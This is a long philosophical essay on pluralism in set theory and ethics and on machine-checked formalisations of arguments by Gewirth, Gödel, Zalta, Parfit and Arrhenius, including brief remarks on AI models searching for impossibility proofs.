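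Freiling's argument convinced few mathematicians. Many objected that it assumed certain very irregular sets have a definite size, or probability of being hit. Their response fits Hamkins's prediction, although this technical objection could have persuaded them even if they had never worked in a universe where the hypothesis is true. Hamkins admits that belief in a single universe is consistent. Someone who holds it can treat all the other universes as useful simulations, as geometers first did with hyperbolic geometry.

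The philosopher Mark Balaguer defends a broader pluralism, on which every mathematical object that could logically exist does exist (Jonas 2019, *Mathematical and moral disagreement*). He still wants 2 + 2 = 4 to be true without qualification, not just true in some structure, so he adds that a statement is true without qualification if it is true in the structure mathematicians have in mind. For arithmetic, that structure is the ordinary whole numbers. In set theory, people's idea of a set may be too vague to pick out one structure, in which case the Continuum Hypothesis is neither true nor false without qualification.

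### The search for one right answer

Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, rejects pluralism about the Continuum Hypothesis. In *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V*, Woodin (2010) accepts that the standard axioms do not give a clear enough picture of the universe of sets. Kurt Gödel's Axiom of Constructibility does, but Woodin thinks it is false because it rules out many large cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. He is looking for an axiom, "V = Ultimate-L", that would describe an equally orderly universe including these cardinals. This axiom would also imply that the Continuum Hypothesis is true.

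Set theorists predict that nobody will find a contradiction in the theory of certain large cardinals, though no formal proof can establish this. In a set of lecture slides, Woodin argues that they could not know such things if the idea of a universe of sets were incoherent, and concludes that the hypothesis must be either true or false. A pluralist can explain the prediction's success differently. If the theory is consistent, it describes some of the universes and nobody will find a contradiction in it, whether or not there are other universes.

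Asperó and Schindler (2025), in *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem*, also argue for a single universe, but they think the continuum hypothesis is false and that exactly one infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. They rely on two axioms from different lines of research, both of which imply this answer. One came from attempts to make the universe as rich as forcing allows, and Woodin himself proposed the other in the 1990s. Asperó and Schindler proved that a strong version of the first implies the second, which they take as a sign that both axioms are natural.

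Woodin's own programme relies on a conjecture that, given certain large cardinals, the universe of sets is close to the part of it that formulas can define in a certain way. In *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024), Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke introduced a kind of infinity that would refute the conjecture if it could consistently exist above those cardinals. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025), Woodin still believes the conjecture. In *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026), Lücke and Poveda treat the question as open.

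Measurements could in principle help us choose between set theories, as they did with geometries. Clarke-Doane (2025), in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, describes a formula that picks out a region of a square. The region has a definite area given suitable large cardinals, but its area is undefined under the Axiom of Constructibility. If a material lost heat only inside this region, the standard version of the equation for its temperature would make sense under the first theory but not the second. But Clarke-Doane does not claim that any real material is like this, and nobody has found an experiment that favours one set theory over another.

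### Can a moral realist be a pluralist?

David Enoch treats moral disagreement like a disagreement about a sum, in which someone has made a mistake. Jonas replies that mathematical realists often don't need to assume a mistake. For example, the standard axioms imply that no set is a member of itself. George Boolos thought sets that broke this rule would be "pathological", while Peter Aczel objected that the rule excluded promising ideas, and worked on a theory without it. If pluralism is true, each was right about one kind of set, and they disagreed only about which kind is worth studying.

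Jonas argues that moral realists cannot say both sides of a moral disagreement are right. In her example, Peter thinks death is the appropriate punishment for people who murder for pleasure, while Mary thinks it is life imprisonment. Jonas argues that a realist cannot reconcile them by saying each is right in a different "moral universe". If a moral universe is the outlook of a culture or religion, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If it is a complete and consistent set of moral facts, a realist must hold that only one such set is correct.

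The second half of this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, since a pluralist about ethics would deny that only one set is correct. Jonas's better reason is that people use moral claims to decide how to act and to cooperate, and they all have to act in the same world. She compares the actual world to the ordinary whole numbers. A moral realist cannot accept two answers about whether to execute an actual murderer, just as a realist about arithmetic cannot accept two answers to a question about those numbers, even if other structures exist.

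Jonas considers two further objections. One is that many mathematicians, including Woodin, are not pluralists and think their opponents are wrong. She answers that pluralism only has to be a coherent option, because then mathematical realism does not by itself imply that one side is mistaken. This is true, but it does not help a realist who rejects pluralism. If Woodin is right about the Continuum Hypothesis, he has to explain how experts such as Asperó and Schindler came to be wrong, just as a moral realist has to explain Peter's or Mary's mistake.

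The other objection is that pluralism makes these disputes merely verbal. If Boolos and Aczel meant different things by "set", they never disagreed. Jonas thinks they were refining a shared idea in different ways, so they were still discussing the same subject. Clarke-Doane is more willing to call such disputes verbal, though he does not mean that they are about words. In his view, reality contains something that fits whichever answer we give, so settling on one teaches us only how we use our words.

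### Why a decision needs one answer

Jonas assumes that moral realists must reject pluralism. Clarke-Doane asks what would happen if they accepted it.

Suppose acts can have two properties, utilitarian goodness and Kantian goodness. Harman's doctor, who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man, learns that doing so would be good in the utilitarian sense and bad in the Kantian sense. She now knows everything about the goodness of the operation, but she still has to decide whether to perform it. Learning from a linguist that English speakers use "good" for the Kantian property would not settle the matter either, because she could still ask whether to be guided by the property they call "good".

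Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument. In G. E. Moore's original version, someone can know every descriptive fact about a thing and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane argues that someone can even know that an act is good, or that they ought to do it, and still wonder whether to do it.

A geometer can accept both answers to the question about parallel lines, but the doctor cannot both operate and not operate. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions, which are questions about what to do, are objective in a way that most mathematical questions are not. He thinks this is possible only because practical questions are not about facts. If they were, there would be facts to suit both sides, as there are in geometry. Clarke-Doane's *Reality and objective truth diverge* argues that realism and objectivity, which people tend to conflate, are in tension, since mathematics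 describes a reality so rich that many of its questions have more than one right answer.

This is a weak kind of objectivity. Someone choosing between tea and coffee may also have to pick one, though neither is the only right choice. The argument does show that people who disagree about the operation cannot settle their dispute as geometers did, by agreeing that both are right, because one wants the doctor to operate and the other wants her not to. But moral realists hope for a fact that would make one side mistaken, and on Clarke-Doane's view there is no such fact.

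### Replies from McGrath, Horwich and Carroll

In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) answers critics of his book, including the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that some facts do settle what to believe or do. On her view, if you know that it will rain tomorrow, that settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that there is a gap even here, because someone who accepts the premises of an argument still has to draw the conclusion. A few logicians reject even the step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". He thinks that settling what to believe or do is an act, so we still have to do it even when we know the facts.

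This reply may concede too much. If even the fact that it will rain does not settle whether to expect rain, the gap between facts and decisions is not unique to ethics. A moral realist could be satisfied if moral facts guided action as well as facts about the weather guide expectations.

McGrath also suggests that goodness may have no rivals. Some philosophers think this about consciousness, because they cannot see how a creature could have a slightly different property instead. If goodness is similar, the doctor never has to choose between two kinds of it. Clarke-Doane answers that the doctor can still ask whether to consult goodness at all. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help. We do not seem to also need to know that helping would be good. Even if, impossibly, it were not good, he says, we should still help the child.

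The example is persuasive, but a realist can explain it. On most realist views, helping is good because the child is drowning and we can save her, so someone who acts for those reasons is already responding to what makes the act good. The example is less persuasive in a difficult case like the doctor's. She knows all the medical facts and wants to know which of them should count most.

Paul Horwich doubts that knowing the moral truth would have any practical importance. Clarke-Doane agrees, and thinks this may explain why moral disagreement lasts. If people who argue about ethics were only trying to discover facts, we might expect them to suspend judgement after centuries of stalemate. On this explanation, they keep arguing because they really disagree about what to do.

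Horwich also thinks that mathematical beliefs are better justified than moral ones, because scientists use mathematical theories to describe physical things such as spacetime. Clarke-Doane objects that modern particle physics does not clearly separate physical things from mathematical ones. He adds that if we believe only in the mathematics that physicists use, we must again explain how our beliefs came to match the truth. Mathematicians could easily have adopted different axioms, and if only some structures are real, those axioms might well have been false.

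The physicist Sean Carroll wants to go further than Clarke-Doane. He accepts mathematics that helps describe the physical world, and treats the rest as claims about what follows from given axioms. On his view, a theorem about enormous infinite sets shows only that anyone who accepts certain axioms can prove it. Clarke-Doane's main objection is that claims about what people can prove are themselves mathematical, and it is hard to be a pluralist about such claims.

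### Is there one answer about what can be proved?

If the Peano axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so someone could add "the Peano axioms are inconsistent" as a new axiom without causing a contradiction. A pluralist who thinks every consistent theory is true of something must say the same of this strange theory.

Logicians can describe a number system in which it is true. The "numbers" in this system include 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra ones that come after all of these. One of the extra numbers acts as a code for a proof that 0 = 1, but it does not correspond to any list of statements that a person could write down, however long they had.

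Clarke-Doane imagines a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it will not stop after any ordinary number of minutes. According to the strange theory, it does stop eventually. It is hard to believe that both answers are right. Carroll accepts that a real machine would never find a contradiction, but regards this as a claim about physical reality. Clarke-Doane replies that nobody will run the machine forever, so the claim is about what would happen if someone did.

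Carroll also doubts that the consistency of a theory is what really matters. But in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory of physics would predict every possible result of an experiment. No experiment could then count for or against it.

Pluralists have a further reason to want one answer. If they say that every consistent theory is true of some part of reality, their claim is unclear unless there is a single fact about which theories are consistent. Clarke-Doane therefore makes an exception for arithmetic. The nineteenth-century mathematician Leopold Kronecker said that God made the whole numbers and people made the rest, which Clarke-Doane changes to say that God made one set of whole numbers and countless variations on everything else.

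Hamkins is less sure about the exception. We explain the whole numbers by saying "1, 2, 3 and so on", and he asks why we are confident that "and so on" has only one meaning. Mathematicians can prove that all structures satisfying a strong version of the Peano axioms have the same form, but this version refers to all sets of whole numbers. If there are many universes, they may contain different sets of whole numbers. He expects someone to eventually invent a method like forcing for arithmetic.

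Philosophers still disagree about whether both sides can be right. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, reports that Picollo and Waxman defend a pluralism on which conflicting theories of arithmetic can each be true in the language of the people who use them. On their view, each theory must be consistent and also play the role in reasoning that arithmetic plays for us. Peter Koellner finds "no convincing case for pluralism" about arithmetic, because our idea of the whole numbers is so clear.

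Cheng thinks the answer depends on the statement. There are good grounds for adding an axiom that the Peano axioms are consistent, rather than one that they are inconsistent. The choice is harder for some statements about whole numbers that Harvey Friedman discovered, which mathematicians can prove only by assuming large cardinals. If these statements are definitely true or false, finding out which may depend on axioms that set theorists dispute.

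Asperó and Schindler use this to argue against accepting facts about arithmetic but not about infinite sets. Anyone who believes in facts about what the axioms prove already believes in facts about whole numbers. Some facts about whole numbers are hard to justify without infinite sets, and some facts about those sets depend on larger ones. They ask where a person could reasonably stop accepting such facts before reaching sets large enough to settle the Continuum Hypothesis.

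A pluralist has a partial answer. Suppose a theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a computer program never stops. If the program did stop, the theory could also prove that it stops, by following the calculation, and would contradict itself. So if the theory is consistent, the program never stops. A mathematician can therefore use large cardinals to learn this kind of fact without believing that there is only one universe of sets. For more complicated statements about whole numbers, a theory's consistency doesn't guarantee that what it proves is true, so the answer does not cover everything that Asperó and Schindler have in mind.

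If Clarke-Doane is right to make an exception for arithmetic, realism and objectivity are not always in tension. Whether the computer stops has one answer, which does not depend on what anyone thinks. Clarke-Doane has an independent reason for the exception, since pluralists need facts about consistency to state their view. A moral realist might hope that ethics is the same, but this reason does not extend to ethics, because pluralists can state their view without moral facts.

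### Does a table exist as well as its particles?

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher, applied a similar idea to ontology in 1950. He distinguished questions asked within a way of speaking from questions about whether to speak that way. Someone who talks about numbers can answer "Is there a prime number above 100?" by calculating that 101 is prime. It follows trivially that numbers exist. A philosopher who is not satisfied with this must be asking whether to talk about numbers at all. Carnap thought that was a practical question about which language is most useful, with no true or false answer.

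W. V. O. Quine disagreed with Carnap and denied that a sharp line separates choosing a language from choosing a theory. Usefulness guides us when we accept atoms or numbers, but in his view we are still deciding what exists. So the two could agree that talking about tables is convenient but disagree about whether that is a reason to believe tables exist.

Clarke-Doane thinks Carnap was right in spirit but wrong to think he could avoid metaphysics. Clarke-Doane himself makes a very large metaphysical claim, that for many philosophical questions, reality is rich enough to fit every answer we might have given.

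Clarke-Doane thinks the study of parts and wholes (mereology), which includes the question about the table, is like mathematics. He thinks the same of the study of possibility and necessity (modality). Many philosophers think you could not have had different parents, because anyone with different parents would have been someone else. Yet you can suppose that you did without logical contradiction. Clarke-Doane sees two kinds of possibility here and thinks neither is more real than the other.

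He groups political philosophy, aesthetics and the theory of knowledge with ethics. A government that learns the death penalty is just in one sense and unjust in another still has to decide whether to abolish it. Similarly, a juror who finds that belief in the defendant's guilt is reasonable by one standard of evidence and unreasonable by another still has to make up her mind.

The sorting is less neutral than it looks. If reality is as rich as Clarke-Doane believes, it contains both tables and numbers, so Hartry Field and the metaphysicians who believe only in particles are wrong. Clarke-Doane could say they are right in a narrower sense of "exist". But they meant to describe everything there is, and would not accept that they had left anything out.

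The dispute over pluralism itself raises the same problem, because Woodin and Hamkins cannot both be right about whether there is only one universe of sets. Clarke-Doane admits that pluralism is hard to state precisely, and suggests that it may be an attitude rather than a belief, like the tolerance Carnap recommended towards different languages. If so, pluralists are proposing a way to do mathematics, which Woodin is free to decline, rather than reporting a discovery about reality.

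Clarke-Doane also thinks that when a question in metaphysics seems to demand one answer, there is usually a related practical question. Doctors may ask whether a patient is still alive when her brain has permanently stopped working but her heart still beats and a ventilator moves air through her lungs. Philosophers could say that she is alive in one sense and not in another, but the doctors would still have to decide whether to switch off the ventilator.

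## Can theories of ethics and of what exists be written as axioms and checked by machine?

Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language in which people could reason about metaphysics and morals "in much the same way as in geometry and analysis" (quoted in Benzmüller and Scott 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*). Philosophers and computer scientists have since translated several ethical and metaphysical arguments into formal systems and run proof checkers on them. Christoph Benzmüller, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, has taken part in much of this work. Most of it uses Isabelle, a proof checker that can also run other programs to search for a proof or for a model, which is an imagined situation in which a set of statements is true.

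### A logic for "ought"

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The standard version extends ordinary logic with one operator, O, which means "it ought to be that". If h stands for "you help your friend move house", then O h means "it ought to be that you help". Gillian Russell's proof of Hume's Law uses a logic of this kind, in which O h is true if you help in every ideal world.

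The standard system has two main axioms and a rule:

- If it ought to be that A implies B, and it ought to be that A, then it ought to be that B.
- If it ought to be that A, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-A.
- Whatever logic can prove ought to be the case. (This is why it comes out as obligatory that 7 is prime.)

The second axiom rules out moral dilemmas. Suppose you have promised to help both Ann and Ben at noon, on opposite sides of town. If you ought to keep both promises, the axioms imply that you ought to help Ann and also that you ought not to, since helping Ben means not helping her. Logicians can avoid the contradiction by using O only for final verdicts, not for what Ross called prima facie duties. But the logic then omits the weighing of duties, which Ross thought was the hard part.

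Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, avoid the standard system partly because of a paradox that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Here is a version about the friend who is moving house:

1. It ought to be that you help her.
2. It ought to be that if you help her, you tell her you are coming.
3. If you don't help her, it ought to be that you don't tell her you are coming.
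4. You don't help her.

By the first axiom, statements 1 and 2 imply that you ought to tell her you are coming. Statements 3 and 4 imply that you ought not to. By the second axiom, both obligations cannot hold, so the four statements are inconsistent. Yet they describe an ordinary situation, in which someone who lets a friend down should at least not let her think that they are on their way.

Changing how we write the "if" in statement 2 or 3 removes the contradiction but does not help much, because the changed statement then follows trivially from one of the others, which it does not do in English. If statement 2 becomes "if you help her, it ought to be that you tell her", it follows from statement 4, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if you don't help, you don't tell her", it follows from statement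 1, because you help in every ideal world.

Many logicians now use an operator with two places, "B is obligatory given A". They rank worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into ideal ones and the rest. B is obligatory given A if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. In the best worlds of all, you help your friend and tell her you are coming, but in the best worlds where you stay at home, you don't tell her. All four statements can be true together on this ranking.

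Philosophers gave up the standard logic because they were more confident that the four statements are compatible than that the axioms were right. They used reflective equilibrium to choose the logic. No program discovered the fault, and a proof checker would have accepted the derivation of the contradiction.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

In 1978 the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents, on pain of self-contradiction. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. If he was right, he achieved what Berry left open as a possibility for followers of Kant, which is to show that only one moral outlook is fully coherent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

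1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that nobody ought to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

The "I" is essential because Gewirth thinks each agent has to reach the conclusion from their own point of view. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) therefore combines a logic of conditional obligation with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who utters them. The paper gives axioms for the concepts in the argument, such as agency and goodness, and Isabelle verified a proof of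 Gewirth's conclusion in under a second.

The steps up to the claim that my freedom and well-being are necessary goods went through much as Gewirth had them. To get from there to a right, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or change three premises:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if the circumstances make that state of affairs impossible.
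- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".

Given these premises, since I must regard my freedom as good, it ought to be that I am free. So it ought to be possible for me to be free. It therefore ought to be that nobody interferes with my freedom, which is what it means to have a right to it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor. The logical problems may be, but the moral conclusion depends mostly on the premise about goodness. A chess player has to regard winning as good, but she need not think that it ought to be the case that she wins, still less that her opponent has a duty to let her. Similarly, a selfish man could agree that he needs freedom for everything he does and still deny, without contradicting himself, that anyone else has a duty to respect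 it, because he would be rejecting a premise. If Hume's Law is right, some premise had to link what agents need with what other people ought to do, and the formal version makes that premise easy to find.

The check established that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the listed premises and that the premises are consistent. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, proved consistency by producing a model of the premises with two possible worlds and one person. But a model with only one person cannot show what happens when one person's freedom conflicts with another's, and people need moral principles mainly for such conflicts.

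*Safety without alignment* (2023) applies the result to AI. It claims that if we accept Gewirth's argument, his principle binds any artificial general intelligence that can reason and acts for purposes, just as it binds any human. It acknowledges that much of this is still only a research plan. A further problem is that an AI could reject the premise about goodness as consistently as the selfish man can.

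### Gödel's proof that God exists

Kurt Gödel worked on a proof of God's existence for decades. In the spring of 1970 he showed some notes on it to the logician Dana Scott, in confidence. Benzmüller and Scott write that Scott soon described a slightly modified version in a seminar, that word spread quickly, and that Scott still feels embarrassed about it.

Gödel starts from the idea of a positive property, which he does not define. He assumes that exactly one of any property and its negation is positive, that any property that a positive property entails is also positive, and that necessary existence is positive. He defines a God-like being as one that has every positive property, and concludes that such a being exists necessarily.

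In 2013 a program called Leo-II, which searches for proofs, found a contradiction in Gödel's own axioms. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, write that it took them a long time to understand what the program had found. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the trouble to Gödel's definition of essence. The contradiction arises roughly like this:

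1. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of the thing's properties. He did not add that the thing must have its essence.
2. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself. A property that nothing could have entails every property, because it has no possible counterexamples. So this empty property is an essence of everything.
3. A thing exists necessarily, on Gödel's definition, only if each of its essences has to belong to something. The empty property cannot belong to anything, so nothing can exist necessarily.
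4. Necessary existence is therefore another property that nothing could have, and it too entails every property. Since it is positive, every property is positive.
5. But then a property and its negation are both positive, which the axioms forbid.

Scott's version adds a clause requiring a thing to have its essence. The empty property is then not an essence of anything, and the contradiction disappears. When the mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem a "minor, fixable bug" on a mailing list, Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, answered that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II did. Both are right, because a few words repaired the axioms, but people had discussed Gödel's proof for about forty years without noticing that the original needed repair.

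Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that every truth is a necessary truth. If you drank tea this morning, you could not have drunk coffee instead. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed this out long before automated provers confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson avoided this consequence by dropping half of the axiom about negations and revising two definitions, but his version allows for more than one God-like being, so it does not prove monotheism.

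In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) used Claude to help translate thirty files of this work from Isabelle into Lean. Lean lists the axioms each proof uses, which confirms that the contradiction in Gödel's version needs no special assumptions about necessity. The files also contain a mirror image of Scott's argument, in which the axioms make the corresponding claims about properties that are not positive. Lean accepts the resulting proof that an evil being necessarily exists. Preferring the original axioms requires some understanding of what "positive" means, which neither set of axioms supplies.

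Proof checkers can also confirm that an argument has a gap. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), a formal treatment of the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, includes counter-models, which are situations where the axioms are true but a supposed consequence is false. A counter-model identifies a particular step that fails, whereas Nietzsche dismissed Spinoza's geometrical format as a whole.

### A paradox about Sherlock Holmes

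Edward Zalta, a philosopher at Stanford University, has developed an axiomatic theory of abstract objects since the 1980s, including numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. He distinguishes two ways of having a property to explain how Sherlock Holmes can be a detective in some sense although nobody could have hired him. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, exemplifies being a detective, while Holmes only encodes it, because it is one of the properties that the stories give him. Zalta's main axiom is that for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition.

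An axiom this generous can lead to contradiction, as Frege's principle that every condition defines a set did. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify. Holmes exemplifies K, since he encodes being a detective but does not exemplify it. Now consider the abstract object that encodes only K. If it exemplifies K, it encodes some property that it does not exemplify. That property must be K, the only one it encodes, so it does not exemplify K. If it does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

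Romane Clark and George Boolos had found this paradox independently, and Zalta had blocked it with a grammatical rule against forming a property name from a formula about encoding. But the rule still allowed such formulas inside descriptions beginning with "the". Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, report that when they put the theory into Isabelle, they could not verify a basic law for property names that contained certain descriptions. They then assumed the law and derived a contradiction. Because the rule allowed such descriptions, they could define a property equivalent to K indirectly, using "the thing that is identical to x and encodes a property it does not exemplify".

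The repaired theory allows such names, but the paradoxical ones do not stand for any property, just as "the largest prime" does not stand for any number. Kirchner and colleagues think the theory lost no important theorems.

Zalta took part in the work that found a contradiction in his own theory, and he changed the theory as a result. Metaphysicians seldom get such a clear reason to revise their views. But someone who believes that only particles exist can accept that all of Zalta's theorems follow from his axioms and still think the main axiom is false. A program could help settle that dispute only by showing that one side's theory is inconsistent.

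### Is a world of barely happy people better?

Some influential formal arguments in ethics need little more than arithmetic. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made one famous in 1984. Suppose that a number can measure how well a person's life goes, and that any life above 0 is worth living. Consider three worlds:

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
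| A+ | 10 at 100 and 10 at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| B | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

A+ seems at least as good as A. The first ten people are just as well off, and the ten extra people have lives well worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare, and no inequality. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that B is better than A.

That may be acceptable, since a life with a welfare of 80 is still good. But the same reasoning applies to B if we add 20 people at 40 and compare the result with a world of 40 people at 64. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are more than 10 million people, each with a welfare of about 1.15, and the argument implies that their world is better than A. Parfit called the general version the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people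 with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

Total utilitarians accept this, since total welfare has risen from 1,000 to about 12 million. People who rank worlds by average welfare can reject the first step, because A+ has a lower average than A. But they must also say that adding one person with a miserable life at −50 to A would be better than adding ten people at 50, because the first addition lowers the average to about 86 and the second lowers it to 75.

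The American philosopher Larry Temkin suggests giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested this in Isabelle by assuming that A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. Isabelle proved that these claims contradict each other if the ranking of possible worlds is transitive, and found a model of them if it is not. Parent and Benzmüller also point out that people who give up transitivity can keep part of it, such as the rule that there are no loops in which each world is better than the next. A could then be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A.

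The drawback is that a planner who starts with A could switch to A+, which is no worse, then to B, which is better, and end up with a world she ranks below A.

Parent and Benzmüller say that a smaller change would also work, giving up transitivity only for "equally good" and keeping it for "better than". This does not help in the example above, because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A must still be better than A+, which contradicts the first step. The smaller change works in their logic because they do not tie each population to exactly one possible world.

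### Theorems that leave no comfortable option

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems about populations. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, shows that if a theory ranks populations by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions, it has at least one of three counter-intuitive consequences. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) sets out another of his theorems, which has four conditions. With 100 as an example of very high welfare and 3 as an example of very low positive welfare, they are roughly these:

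1. Some group of people at 100, say a million of them, is at least as good as any population at 3, however large.
2. Raising the million people to 101 and adding any number of people at 1 would not make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everybody to be at 2 as for a million to be at 101 and the rest at 1.
4. It would be better for everybody to be at 3 than for the same number of people to be at 2.

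No transitive ranking meets all four conditions. The last two imply that a large population at 3 is better than the unequal population. The first implies that the million people at 100 are at least as good as that large population, and so better than the unequal one. The second condition rules this out. Parfit's first step is easier to resist than any of these conditions, because A+ does nothing for the ten people in A, whereas the second condition describes a change that benefits everyone in the original group.

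*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives the repugnant conclusion from even less. It assumes that a population with equal welfare is better than another of the same size if everyone in it has higher welfare, and that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a slight drop in welfare. Repeating the slight drop many times leads from excellent lives to ones barely worth living. Some philosophers reply that one of the drops is not slight, because at that point a life loses something that no number of extra lives could make up for.

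Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, the best known impossibility theorem, concerns ways of combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a loop. Arrow showed that with three or more options, every method fails at least one of three simple conditions: the group should prefer x to y if everyone does, its choice between x and y should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get their way. Liang proved the theorem in Lean 4 in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*.

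*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about individual rationality. According to the theorem, people whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some quantity. Nobody seems to have published a Lean version of Arrhenius's theorems, although the argument above is short enough that writing one would be a modest exercise.

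When a proof is this short, checking it by machine adds little to anyone's confidence in it. Such theorems mainly show people that they have to make a choice. Before Arrhenius's proof, a philosopher could accept all four of his conditions and expect someone to find a theory that met them. Now she has to reject one of them or give up transitivity, and she will probably choose whichever loss seems least bad. The proof cannot settle that choice, but it does add to her knowledge of the subject. George Boolos faced the same kind of choice over the axiom of Replacement.

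### Could AI find more of these theorems?

One proposal from 2026 is that AI models should search for new proofs of this kind. Models may be bad at most moral philosophy because nobody knows how to judge their answers, but people can check a proof. The mathematics is usually simple. The hard part is finding premises that people already believe and that together imply a surprising conclusion, and a model can try many more combinations than a philosopher.

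The proposal's author asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, but the results were weak. One proved something already fairly obvious, that people cannot avoid Arrhenius's theorem by being uncertain which moral theory is true. In another, the conclusion came entirely from a definition, and one of the premises was irrelevant. The third was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

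Three quick attempts are poor evidence of what a longer search would find, and AI models have now solved mathematical problems far harder than these. A program could also catch some of the faults. Lean can list the axioms each proof depends on, and Benzmüller used this to find that one step in a repaired version of Gödel's argument did not need an axiom that the earlier proof had used. The same method would expose an irrelevant premise in a proof about ethics.

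A program can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't check in the same way whether the theorem is worth having. Anyone can produce endless sets of inconsistent premises, and most are uninteresting because nobody was tempted to believe every premise in the set. Arrhenius's theorem matters because thoughtful people find each of his conditions hard to give up. AI models will probably find more theorems like it, but philosophers will have to pick them out from many equally valid ones and then decide which premise to reject.

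### Translating moral concepts into symbols

A natural objection to this project is that checking is easy but expressing moral concepts in symbols without distorting them is hard. Chisholm's paradox supports this objection, since it came from a plausible way of translating "if". The formal version of Gewirth's argument also supports it, because one of its premises is that somebody interferes with a state of affairs whenever the circumstances make it impossible. It follows that if an avalanche traps a skier who is alone on a mountain, somebody has interfered with her freedom. Isabelle accepts the premise because it is consistent with the others.

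In another example, Parent and Benzmüller dropped transitivity, and Isabelle found a model containing a world in which both A and A+ are true. No world can have a population of exactly ten and exactly twenty, but the axioms did not exclude this. Their conclusion survives because the three claims also hold in a model with three separate worlds, where A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is as good as A.

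Mathematical statements can also be mistranslated into formal language, as Kevin Buzzard's faulty two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But mathematicians agree about what "prime" means, and if someone defines it wrongly in Lean, they can quickly find a number that the definition misclassifies. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is. Some think it consists in pleasure, others in getting what one wants, and others in things like health and friendship, whether or not one wants them. Anyone who defined well-being formally would have to choose among these views.

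Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reply that a formal theory can include meaning postulates instead of defining such words. These are axioms about how a concept relates to others. One of theirs is that if a purpose is good for an agent, whatever the agent needs to achieve it is also good for the agent. They propose to judge the postulates by whether the right conclusions follow from them and the wrong ones do not.

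This is a sensible method, and Buzzard used a similar one when he took the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as evidence that its definitions were right. But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added some of their postulates because they could not derive Gewirth's conclusion without them. Deriving it is therefore weak evidence that the postulates capture what people mean by "good" or "interfere". Cases that played no part in choosing the postulates are a better test, and one of the postulates fails in the avalanche case.

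Even an imperfect translation can make a disagreement more precise. Gewirth's critics had long suspected that he moved too quickly from "I value my freedom" to "other people must respect it". They can now name the axiom they reject, and his defenders can argue for it or look for a better one.

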